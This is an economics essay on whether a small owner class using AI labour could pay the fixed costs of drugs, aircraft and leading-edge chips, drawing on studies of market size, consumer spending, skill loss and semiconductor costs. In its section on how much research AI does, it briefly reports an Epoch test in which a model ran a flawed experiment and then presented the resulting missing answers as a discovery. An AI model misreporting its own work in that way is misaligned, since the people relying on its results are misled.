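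Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*, keep prices fixed and ask when a poor country can industrialise. If international trade is costly, the country's factories have to cover their set-up costs from sales at home. This requires a leading sector, such as farming or exports, to grow and its income to reach enough people to create demand for a broad range of manufactures.

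Their historical example is Colombia, which had two export booms with very different results. In the mid-nineteenth century it exported tobacco, which grew on large plantations. The profits went to a few landowners, who spent them on imported luxuries, and little local industry followed. Coffee exports grew rapidly some decades later. Coffee suited small family farms, so the money reached many households, which bought ordinary goods that Colombian factories could make.

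Two booms in one country are weak evidence, since much else changed in Colombia between them. The example also fits less well for an owner class that controlled the whole world economy. The planters' money supported manufacturers in other countries, but this class could only buy from producers within its own economy. The lesson that still applies is that rich people's spending doesn't simply replace the spending of the poor, because a factory that makes cheap cloth gains nothing when its former customers' income goes to someone who buys silk.

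### What rich buyers will pay

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1953 that progressive taxes would discourage innovation, because they would make the rich less willing to pay for new goods. Foellmi and Zweimüller's 2006 model shows how he could be right. It keeps the hierarchy of needs, but each company sets its own price, with no older production method to limit how much it can charge.

A company can charge a high price and sell only to the rich, or cut its price until the poor buy too. Suppose a unit costs 1 to make and there are a hundred people, ten of them rich. At a price of 20, only the rich buy, and the company makes a profit of 190. At 2.90, everybody buys, and the profit is again 190. In the model, companies that make necessities choose the low price and those that make luxuries choose the high one.

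New goods start out as luxuries. As incomes grow, the poor can afford more kinds of goods, and eventually the company that makes each one cuts its price to reach them. The wait is

years until the poor buy = ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*

where *s* is the share of existing goods that the poor can afford and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the number of goods. If that number grows by 2% a year, the wait is 35 years when the poor can afford half of all goods and 230 years when they can afford 1%. Many products that are now ordinary began as toys for the rich, and their makers could look forward to a mass market later. In the hard case there would be no mass market to look forward to, so the first buyers would have to pay for everything.

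In this model, the rich pay enough that more inequality leads to more innovation, as long as the goods don't differ too much in urgency. This holds both when the rich gain at the expense of the poor and when fewer rich people share the same total income. The rich already own one of everything, so extra money raises the price they will pay for new goods without requiring more production labour. The poor buy fewer goods, which frees the workers who made them to do research.

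The result weakens if an older method of production limits prices, as in Foellmi and Zweimüller's 2016 paper. People who already have every modern good then spend any extra money on traditional products, so moving money among them changes nothing, and making a billionaire richer doesn't help pay for new inventions.

Inequality can also change the kind of innovation that companies pursue. Foellmi and Zweimüller describe a model they built earlier with Tobias Wuergler, in which companies either invent high-quality products for the rich or find ways to mass-produce existing ones for the poor. Inequality favours inventing for the rich, which speeds up growth if progress comes mainly from new products and slows it if progress comes mainly from learning to mass-produce.

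In all these models, a seller can get buyers to pay what a product is worth to them. That is harder when there are very few buyers. Once a company has spent its $20 billion, a lone customer can refuse to pay more than the cost of making one unit, and the company has nobody else to sell to. Companies that foresaw this would insist on firm orders before starting work, as shipyards do with yachts. Owners could solve the problem by placing such orders or by running the laboratories themselves.

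### New drugs and the size of their markets

Comparisons across countries don't clearly show whether inequality helps or hurts growth. In one study that Foellmi and Zweimüller review, Robert Barro found that inequality was associated with faster growth in rich countries and slower growth in poor ones. Drug development can be studied more closely, because researchers can count the new drugs for each group of diseases and compare them with the money available to pay for them.

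A good drug creates its own market, which makes it hard to tell whether larger markets lead to more new drugs. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by using the ageing of the baby boomers. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how the market for that category would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if only the number and incomes of people of each age had changed. New drugs could not affect how many Americans had been born in 1950, so a link between these market changes and the arrival of new drugs probably meant that market size influenced research.

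As the baby boomers aged, fewer new drugs appeared for young people and more for the middle-aged. A 1% increase in a category's potential market came with a 6% increase in new drugs, including generics. The increase was 4% for non-generic drugs and 4 to 6% for drugs with a wholly new active ingredient. Acemoglu and Linn also found that actual sales rose by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market. Innovation therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual sales, which makes these large effects more plausible.

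Later estimates are mostly lower. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales from fourteen countries between 1997 and 2007. They used national income and the number of deaths from each type of disease to isolate changes in demand that new drugs hadn't caused. They found that a 10% larger market brought only 2.3% more new drugs. They suggest this may be because rival drugs push down one another's margins and because companies develop the easiest ideas first. Most other estimates they review are around 5%, though two studies of American policy changes found nearly 28%, one for vaccines and the other for early clinical trials.

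These differences matter a great deal when the market shrinks. If the market fell to a tenth of its present size and innovation were proportional to sales, the number of new drugs would fall by 90%. With the estimate from Dubois and colleagues, it would fall by only about 41%. Both figures are guesses, because no study has observed a market shrink by nearly that much.

The studies also do not show whether the number of patients matters separately from their spending. When a large generation reaches middle age, the number of patients and their total income rise together. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the profit from a drug is a fixed share of the total income of the people who need it, so a few rich patients would be as profitable as many poorer ones with the same total income. Their data fit this model but would also fit one in which only the number of patients mattered.

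If market size depends on total spending, the owners could easily afford drug research. Dubois and colleagues estimate that each new drug requires $2.5 billion in extra revenue, roughly half of which goes on making and distributing it. Regulators in the United States approve about 50 new drugs a year. Supporting that many would take $125 billion, or 1.25% of the combined income of 10,000 owners who each receive $1 billion a year. Development has become more expensive since 2007, but even at four times the cost, the owners would spend only 5% of their income.

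Sales don't pay for all the research behind new drugs. In 2004 America's National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research, while members of the drug industry's main trade association spent about $40 billion. Some of this public research seems to respond little to the market. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no effect on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D began subsidising older Americans' prescriptions in 2006, although another study had found that the programme led companies to start more clinical trials. An owner class would therefore have to fund basic science deliberately, because its drug purchases wouldn't.

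### Few patients and very high prices

Drugs for rare diseases come closest to a real test of whether a few buyers can support research. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits and seven years without direct competition to companies that develop drugs for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Acemoglu and Linn cite work by Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel, who found that deaths among people with rare diseases fell relative to deaths from other diseases after the law came in.

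Some of these drugs earn a great deal from very few people. In 2019 Novartis launched Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that can kill infants. A single treatment cost $2.1 million. At that price, treating fewer than 500 patients a year would bring in $1 billion, and the drug's annual sales have exceeded $1 billion.

High prices don't always make up for having few buyers. Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in Europe, treated an inherited disorder that affects one or two people in a million. Its makers charged about $1 million and found only one paying patient. They gave up the European licence in 2017.

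Even the successful rare-disease drugs have many more payers than patients. Hardly any family could afford $2.1 million for an infant's treatment, so insurers and governments pay, using premiums and taxes from hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom will never need the drug. These drugs are therefore good evidence that a product can survive with very few users, but weaker evidence that it can survive with very few payers.

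Spinal muscular atrophy affects about one baby in 10,000. A class of 10,000 owners with a stable population would see roughly one case every 80 years. No company would develop a drug for that one sale, so the owners would have to insure one another. There are about 7,000 known rare diseases. If a treatment for each cost $2 billion to develop, the total would be $14 trillion, which spread over 50 years is an affordable 2.8% of the owners' income. (Companies would also have to test the drugs on people outside the owner class, since there would be too few patients within it.)

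### What the richest tenth spend today

People who think the economy already depends on the rich often cite a figure from Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm. *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (Bloomberg, September 2025) reported the firm's estimate that the highest-earning tenth of Americans accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending. Moody's later changed how it allowed for taxes, and its figure for 2025 as a whole is 45.8%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

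Official surveys give about half as much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share at 22.9% for 2024, slightly lower than ten years earlier. An experimental government series, which adjusts the survey to match total consumption in the national accounts, gives 25.7% for 2023. Horwich notes that this share has barely moved since 2000, when it was 26.3% (*Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, 2026).

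Moody's infers each income group's spending by using data on wealth and financial assets to estimate how much the group saves, then subtracting that from its after-tax income. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the richest tenth receive only about 30 to 37% of income after taxes and benefits. They also save more of their income than other people do, so their share of spending should be even lower.

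The survey, by contrast, probably understates rich people's share of spending. It captures less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts, and rich people are especially reluctant to answer questions about money. Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimates, doesn't insist on the 45% figure but is confident that the share has risen over several decades. Fortune (2026) reported his June 2026 estimate that spending by the top fifth had grown by 4% after inflation over the past year, while everyone else's had not changed.

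If Levy is right about incomes, the true share is probably between a quarter and a third. The rest of the population would then account for at least two thirds of consumer spending, and companies would lose that share of their consumer sales if this spending vanished and owners bought no more than before. They would lose more than half even if the Moody's figure were correct.

The richest tenth of American households number about 13 million, enough to support a mass market of their own, so these figures are not evidence that an economy could run on a tiny number of customers. Spending also rises much more slowly than income. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, households in the top fifth had almost 16 times the pre-tax income of those in the bottom fifth but spent only 4.2 times as much.

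### Which products could survive on few buyers

The safest products are those that companies buy in large numbers, such as trucks, machine tools and industrial robots. Chips for data centres are also in this group, though the factories that make them now depend on phone buyers too.

Aircraft might do better than most consumer goods because the industry already sells small numbers of very expensive products. Airbus sold only 251 of its largest airliner, the A380, and never recovered the roughly $25 billion it spent on development. If 10,000 owners shared that cost, each would pay $2.5 million, which is little compared with the price of a private jet. They would want smaller aircraft than the A380, but those need advanced engines too.

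Whether a small owner class could sustain the market for a drug depends largely on how common the disease is. Almost any owner might get cancer or dementia, and someone with $1 billion a year to spend would pay an enormous amount for a cure. Drugs for rare diseases would still be produced only if owners agreed to share the cost.

Products that improve a little each year are most at risk from having few buyers. In the model that Acemoglu and Linn use, a new drug can't cost much more than the previous best one unless it works much better, because patients would buy the older drug instead. Similarly, an owner might pay $2 million for her first phone if there were no other way to get one, but she probably wouldn't pay that much again for a slightly better camera. A small improvement is worth making if a billion customers each pay $20 extra for it, but 10,000 customers would each have to pay $2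 million extra to bring in the same revenue. If they won't pay enough to cover the cost of the improvement, the company will keep selling the old model.

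## Which fixed costs AI labour would remove

A small improvement doesn't need a billion buyers if it is cheap to develop. In Saint-Paul's model, the fixed cost consists entirely of salaries, which AI labour can save. Real companies also pay for test flights and clean rooms, and wait years before the first sale. Hiring an AI system instead of an engineer doesn't remove those expenses or the wait.

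### What the money pays for

Cheap AI labour would affect some fixed costs much more than others:

| Fixed cost | Example | Effect of cheap AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design work | Laying out a chip's circuits | Removes most of it |
| Upkeep of rare skills | Training the few people who can repair a certain machine | Removes most of it, once AI has the skill |
| Experiments and testing | Trying a drug on patients | Reduces it |
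| Tools and plant | Building a fab | Reduces it, but a plant still has a smallest workable size |
| Waiting time | Interest on money spent years before the first sale | Shortens some waits, but may make each year of waiting cost more |

The product in the earlier example has a fixed cost of $20 billion and a margin of $100 per unit. Suppose $8 billion of the fixed cost pays for research and design, $2 billion for keeping up skills, $4 billion for experiments and $6 billion for tools and plant. If AI labour cut the first two by 99%, experiments by half, and tools and plant by a third, the fixed cost would fall to $6.1 billion and the break-even volume would fall from 200 million units to 61 million. Each of the 10,000 owners would have to contribute $610,000 instead of $2 million.

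These figures are invented, but any similar split of costs gives a similar result. Once AI has taken over the staff's work, further cuts in the price of AI labour save little. In the example, making it free would save only another $100 million, because nearly all the remaining cost is for physical things.

### How much research AI does now

The hard case assumes that AI can do all research and design work. Today's systems can't, but they already do a good deal of it at the companies that make them. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March (Soni 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside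 frontier labs* and relies on ratings by the company's own models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours and doubling about every 3.6 months.

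The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work inside AI companies also seems harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time and compares estimates on METR's scale with the companies' own data. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

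Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. One model ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a discovery about those models.

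The highest score had risen to 82% by the following month, when Hong (2026) reported new results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Still, none of the six models she tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The costs of research and design will probably fall unevenly. A chip layout is relatively easy to check against a list of requirements, so AI could take over layout work early. Deciding which chip to develop takes judgement, and a company finds out only years later whether it chose well. An owner class that still depended on people for such decisions would need far fewer people than companies employ now, but it would have to keep training them.

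### The step that holds up the rest

Replacing most of a research team may speed up research much less than expected. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain why in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which models production across the whole economy as a set of essential tasks. Doing more of one task can't make up for a lack of another, so the slowest-improving tasks, which they call weak links, hold back total output.

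Suppose research consists of thinking and testing, in equal parts, with an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5. A version of their formula then gives

research output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ thinking + 0.5 ÷ testing)

If a laboratory starts with 1 unit of thinking and 1 unit of testing, its output is 1. With the same amount of testing, ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.8, and unlimited thinking raises it only to 2. The laboratory can go above 2 only by doing more tests.

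Jones and Tonetti find weak links in the historical record too. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity would have barely grown by 2023, even though the machines already in use kept getting better. They expect automation to speed up growth very gradually, leaving output 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. They describe these numbers as very preliminary, chiefly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated at different dates.

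The weak links in the forecast are tasks that people still do. Full automation eliminates those tasks. In one version of the model, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive, although the first 75 years look much the same as in the other versions. The forecast is therefore of little use for judging the hard case of full automation, but the reasoning about weak links still applies because experiments can also hold up research.

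AI companies offer a glimpse of this because they already use AI heavily in research. Progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks is roughly twice as fast as before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The website Globaia notes in its summary that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

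AI now writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. AI could take over the reviewing too, but the company would still need computing power to train and test new models. According to a guess in Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own estimate implies something nearer 40 times, which the post describes as much too high.

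### Research that keeps getting harder

It has taken more and more research to keep up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. They measured research by dividing what companies spent on it by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure includes laboratory equipment as well as people.

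An 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year. If the trend continued, research that AI had made ten times cheaper would return to its old cost after 34 years, and research made a hundred times cheaper would do so after 69. AI labour can offset this rise for longer if it keeps getting cheaper by more than 7% a year. But if only the thinking gets cheaper, the growing cost of equipment will eventually make up most of the total.

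An owner class content with present chips could skip this research and pay only to keep the plants running.

### Experiments, plant and waiting

AI labour can reduce the cost of experiments. Robots can run a laboratory day and night, and better analysis can rule out bad ideas before anyone tests them. A company that used to build ten engine prototypes might then need only three. It would still have to build those three, because a simulation's accuracy depends on the measurements it is based on. New materials and living bodies are especially hard to simulate.

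Drug trials are particularly hard to speed up. To find out whether a drug delays dementia by ten years, researchers have to give it to patients for ten years, unless they find an earlier sign they trust. AI can choose a more promising drug and handle the paperwork, but it can't speed up the ageing that the trial has to observe.

Part of the cost of tools and plant is also labour. The price of a chipmaking machine includes the wages of the people who designed and assembled it, and of workers at the companies that made its lenses, steel and pumps. Since most of the economy's income goes to labour, automating the whole supply chain could eventually make a plant much cheaper than automating the plant alone. The one-third saving in the $20 billion example may therefore be too low.

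AI labour can't so easily divide a plant into smaller ones. A machine that can process thousands of wafers a week costs about as much if it processes only ten. Cheap design work could help, because engineers might develop small machines that nobody has yet found worth designing. Until they do, a small owner class has to pay for a large plant.

Waiting is the odd one out, because AI might make it more expensive. Money spent on a product can't earn a return elsewhere until the product sells. If *r* is the yearly return on other investments, then

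cost at the first sale = money spent × e^(*r* × years of waiting)

If money could otherwise earn a 5% return, spending $1 billion on a drug ten years before its launch costs the equivalent of $1.65 billion at launch. If owners could instead invest the money in automated industry, which in Binder's calculation grows at a rate of 0.59 a year after construction delays, the same drug would cost the equivalent of $365 billion.

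If the owners reinvested as much as Binder's patient planner does, their income would also have grown about 25-fold over the ten years, but the wait would still make the drug 15 times as expensive relative to their income. Owners who cared only about returns would postpone such projects until growth slowed, although one who feared dementia might not want to wait.

### Why AI labour still has a price

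AI labour runs on chips that owners could use for something else. A server that designs engines can't control warehouse robots at the same time, so using it for engine design costs the owner whatever the robots would have earned. Computing power is scarce even at AI companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

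The Australian economist John Quiggin estimates in *Will fewer kids mean fewer scientists* that the world has roughly 3 million researchers, based on a count of Google Scholar profiles. On Binder's central assumption, a $425,000 server does the work of a hundred people, so replacing all the researchers would take 30,000 servers. These would cost the owners about $13 billion, or 0.13% of a year's income for the class of 10,000.

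If matching a person took a hundred times as much computing power, which is within Binder's range, the servers would cost $1.3 trillion. The owners could still afford them, but they would no longer use a thousand AIs to research a slight improvement to a camera.

AI labour also depends on the industry it would help sustain. Those 30,000 servers contain 240,000 chips. If a chip had a fixed cost of $20 billion and only those 240,000 were sold, each would have to contribute $83,000 towards it, which is more than the full server cost per chip on Binder's figures. If AI needed a hundred times as many chips, each would have to contribute only $830. Less efficient AI would therefore make research more expensive but would also help keep chip factories in business.

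If those factories closed, AI labour would become scarcer each year as the servers wore out. The software containing the engineers' skills would survive, but owners would have fewer machines to run it on.

### How many people it takes to maintain technology

The cost of maintaining rare skills is easy to overlook because companies record it as ordinary wages and governments record it as education spending. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quotes a 2010 estimate by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross that it takes between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the technology of the time, without necessarily improving it. The upper figure was roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China.

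Stross thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Some skills need only a few hundred people, but they have to be replaced as they retire. A niche of 500 has to train about 20 newcomers a year, assuming 25-year careers, and it needs teachers and some allowance for dropouts. In a longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Stross adds that products have become much harder to maintain. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could repair nearly everything with the tools and knowledge on board, but an airliner's crew can't.

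In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, Quiggin (posting as John Q, 2025) points out that in the late twentieth century the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials. Their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980.

He also estimates that the United States could support its present way of life with about 600 million people, including the foreign workers who produce its imports and their suppliers. He assumes a US population of 400 million, which is about 60 million too high, so his method would give a slightly lower total using the correct figure.

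Quiggin's evidence is better than Stross's because it comes from economies that existed, while Stross made an informed guess. But it can only show that a certain number of people was enough. Nobody has tried to run an advanced economy with 100 million people and no trade, so the minimum might be well below either figure. One of Quiggin's readers bet that it could be as low as 500,000 with good automation.

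AI labour could replace the people in these estimates as workers, but not as customers. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, thought that losing the rest of the world would worsen the problem of fixed costs. He guessed that a billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer without everyone else.

### What happened in Tasmania

A population that is too small may lose skills even if it tries to pass them on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia over 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand inhabitants had the simplest set of tools ever recorded in a living society. They had lost some of their ancestors' tools and never developed others that people made 150 km to the north.

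In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck, and they become the next generation's examples. The average skill changes by

change per generation = β × (0.577 + ln *N*) − α

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. A larger population produces more lucky copies. To keep a skill from declining, it needs at least

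*N* = e^(α ÷ β − 0.577)

The population needed to keep a skill depends heavily on how well people can copy it. If α is nine times β, the minimum is about 4,500 people. Halving α, the size of learners' mistakes, lowers the minimum to 51.

Critics doubt that this is what happened. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers make elaborate tools where their environment is risky, so simple tools may have been good enough for the Tasmanians. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and the complexity of tools. They also questioned whether people in such societies seek out the best craftsman to learn from, since many learn from their parents. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), found the theory plausible but noted that it seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence.

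The criticism weakens Tasmania as an example but does not disprove the mechanism. Modern engineers, unlike the Tasmanians, have books, drawings and recordings. One of Farrell's readers argued that the comparison is therefore irrelevant, because nearly everything worth knowing is now written down.

### Specialists that owners can copy

An AI specialist is even easier to preserve than a book. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes both α (the average loss in copying) and β (the variation between copies) zero, so a skill never declines, whatever the number of copies. Exact copying also rules out accidental improvements, so any improvement has to come from research.

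Stross's niche then needs no pool of 500 people. Suppose a small economy has enough work for only five specialists of a certain kind. If they are human, one retires every five years, and somebody has to run a course for a single student. If they are AI systems, owners store one copy and run five. When the work is done, the same servers can run a specialist in something else. (In August 2026 Anthropic already had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time.)

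The savings add up across an economy's niches. If there are 100,000 niches with 500 people in each, they employ 50 million people, not counting teachers. If the owners' economy needs only five specialists' worth of work from each niche, AI systems equivalent to 500,000 people can do it. On Binder's central figure, that takes 5,000 servers, which cost about $2.1 billion.

AI labour removes the main skills-related reason to think that a technological society must be large. But copying creates a new risk, because all the copies share the same blind spots. One of 500 human engineers may notice a mistake that the others have learned to make, while 500 copies of one AI system may all miss it. Owners could reduce this risk by keeping several different systems, but they would have to pay to develop each one.

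The harder problem is know-how that nobody wrote down. AI is very good at repeating work when it has complete instructions. One test gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A factory's instructions are never that complete. A commenter on Farrell's post mentioned pairs of factories with the same equipment and plans whose productivity and quality differed dramatically because their staff weren't in contact.

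People could probably rediscover a single lost skill of this kind, but an economy that lost thousands at once would be in much more trouble. Another reader thought that such know-how could always be rediscovered, since whoever first built a thing had no manual. A third replied that the first builder worked among other experts, had suppliers who already knew their trades, and had only one new thing to work out.

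Robots could learn unwritten skills by watching people work or by practising on real machines. Practice uses time and material, but once one robot has learned to align a certain kind of mirror, every other robot can copy the skill. People have to learn it again in each generation. Some know-how, though, applies to only one machine and changes as that machine wears, so a copy made last year may be out of date.

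Owners would therefore do best to have AI systems learn from skilled workers while they are still on the job. A company that closes a production line before automating it may have to rediscover what made the parts fit, even if it kept every drawing.

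## How the chip industry pays its fixed costs

Leading-edge chips are a good test of whether a few buyers can support an advanced industry, because the fixed costs are very high and the companies that pay them publish accounts. Firms such as Apple and Nvidia design the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using machines from toolmakers such as the Dutch firm ASML. Each company recovers its fixed costs from its own customers, so whoever buys the finished phone or server pays a small share of the fixed costs of every company in the chain.

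### Research, plant and machines

A new generation of chips starts with a new process, the series of steps that turns a blank wafer into working circuits. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach full output. TSMC's operating expenses, which are mostly research, take about 8% of revenue, or about $14 billion a year on 2026 sales of about $176 billion. Its next big process is due in 2028, three years after the last one, so research for one generation costs at most about $40 billion.

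Factories are another fixed cost. Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which he said would probably pay for four or more plants, including some that package finished chips. That suggests each plant costs up to $25 billion, including its machines.

The most expensive machines print circuit patterns on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 in 2025, including four of a newer type called High-NA, which prints finer detail. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives the revenue from all 48 as €11.6 billion, which works out to about €240 million each. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts a High-NA machine at around €350 million and a standard one at €170 to 200 million. The price for a standard machine looks too low, since ASML's totals imply about €230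 million.

Nearly all these machines go to five companies: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, and the memory makers SK hynix and Micron. ASML already makes one of the world's most complicated products for a handful of customers. It spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025. Sales of simpler machines help cover that spending, but if the EUV machines had to cover it all, each would have to contribute about €98 million. If ASML sold only five a year, each would have to contribute €940 million.

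ASML's customers have also helped pay for research before there was a product to buy. In 2012, when extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was years behind schedule, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research and bought 23% of its shares. A small owner class could use the same arrangement to protect a supplier with only one customer, who might otherwise refuse to pay after the supplier had spent its own money on research.

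A chip designer has its own fixed costs, which it pays again for every new product. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a complex chip for a 2-nanometre process, the newest in volume production, costs about $725 million, including testing and software. The designer also needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A set costs tens of millions of dollars, and a design error can mean replacing some of the masks. AI labour could save most of the cost of the design work and, by reducing errors, some of the cost of replacement masks.

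### Learning by making chips

The first wafers from a new process contain many faulty chips. The yield is the share that work, and in the simplest model it depends on the area of the chip, *A*, and the number of defects per square centimetre, *D*:

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

A large chip is more likely to have a defect than a small one. A phone's main processor covers about 1 cm², and the largest AI accelerators (chips built to train and run AI systems) cover about 8 cm². A standard wafer has room for roughly 640 of these phone processors or 65 of these accelerators.

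| Defects per cm² | Working phone chips per wafer | Working AI accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 388 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 579 | 29 |

Engineers bring the defect rate down by making wafers and tracing what went wrong, so yield improves with experience. In a 1994 paper on memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% each time a company's total past output doubled. At that rate, an economy that had made an eighth as many chips would be three doublings behind and would pay about twice as much for each one. The early stage appears to be expensive for TSMC too, as its finance chief told investors to expect the rapid expansion of 2-nanometre production to lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026.

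Besides bringing in money, phone chips give a manufacturer something to sell while it is still learning a new process. At a defect rate of 0.5, it could sell more than half its phone chips but would get barely one accelerator from each wafer. For years Apple's phone chips were among the first products on each new TSMC process, and AI accelerators followed later. Tom's Hardware quotes ASML's chief executive in early 2026 saying that accelerators were only then moving from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre processes, while TSMC's customers were already preparing 2-nanometre chips for phones and computers.

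An economy without phone buyers would have to pay for this learning another way. Designers could assemble accelerators from several small chips, or include spare circuits so that a chip with one defect still works. Both practices are already common. AI systems might also trace defects with fewer trial wafers, though somebody would still have to make and measure those wafers.

### A fab that stands almost idle

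The minimum efficient scale of a fab, the smallest output at which it reaches its lowest cost per chip, depends largely on its machines. ASML rates its current standard EUV machine at up to 220 wafers an hour. If it runs three quarters of the time and each wafer needs 20 passes, one machine can handle about 72,000 wafers a year, enough for 2.1 million large accelerators. A fab also needs dozens of other types of machine, each with its own speed, and has to be big enough to keep them all reasonably busy. It needs at least two of each important type so that a breakdown doesn't stop production.

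Suppose a fab costs $25 billion, lasts five years and processes 20,000 wafers a month. It would cost $5 billion a year and, at the lower of the two defect rates, could make 7 million accelerators a year. If sales of those accelerators also had to cover all of TSMC's research, fixed costs would come to about $2,700 per accelerator.

On Binder's central assumption, 30,000 servers with 240,000 accelerators could do the work of all the world's researchers. A fab that made only those 240,000 accelerators in a year would run at about 3% of capacity, and each accelerator would carry $79,000 in fixed costs. No company today would build such a plant, but the fixed costs would total $19 billion a year, or $1.9 million for each of the 10,000 owners, which is 0.19% of their income. If the owners stopped developing new manufacturing processes and paid only for the fab, their share would fall to 0.05%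 of income.

Producing far below the minimum efficient scale is wasteful, but a rich owner class could afford the waste at one plant. The owners might also avoid some of the waste. Electron beams can draw a circuit directly on a wafer without a mask. They are much too slow for mass production, but that matters less if the owners want only a few thousand wafers a year. Japanese researchers have built a "minimal fab" from small machines that process wafers half an inch across, although it makes far simpler chips than TSMC does.

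### Sixteen million phones or 40,000 accelerators

A chip designer pays TSMC by the wafer, so its own break-even volume depends on the cost of the design and the masks. If these cost $800 million, the designer would break even after selling 16 million phone processors at a plausible margin of $50 each, or 40,000 AI accelerators at a plausible margin of $20,000 each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that its Blackwell accelerators would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. He also said the research behind them cost about $10 billion, which is a better guide than $800 million to the cost of continuing to make the most advanced chips.

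| Product | Fixed cost | Margin per chip | Break-even volume | Chips per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | $800 million | $50 | 16 million | 1,600 |
| AI accelerator | $800 million | $20,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| AI accelerator on the scale of Blackwell | $10 billion | $20,000 | 500,000 | 50 |

A class of 10,000 people could not buy enough phone processors to cover the cost of designing one, but for people who own data centres, buying enough of either accelerator to cover its design cost would be an ordinary order. The 240,000 accelerators for research would alone cover the cost of the cheaper design six times over and nearly half the cost of the more expensive one.

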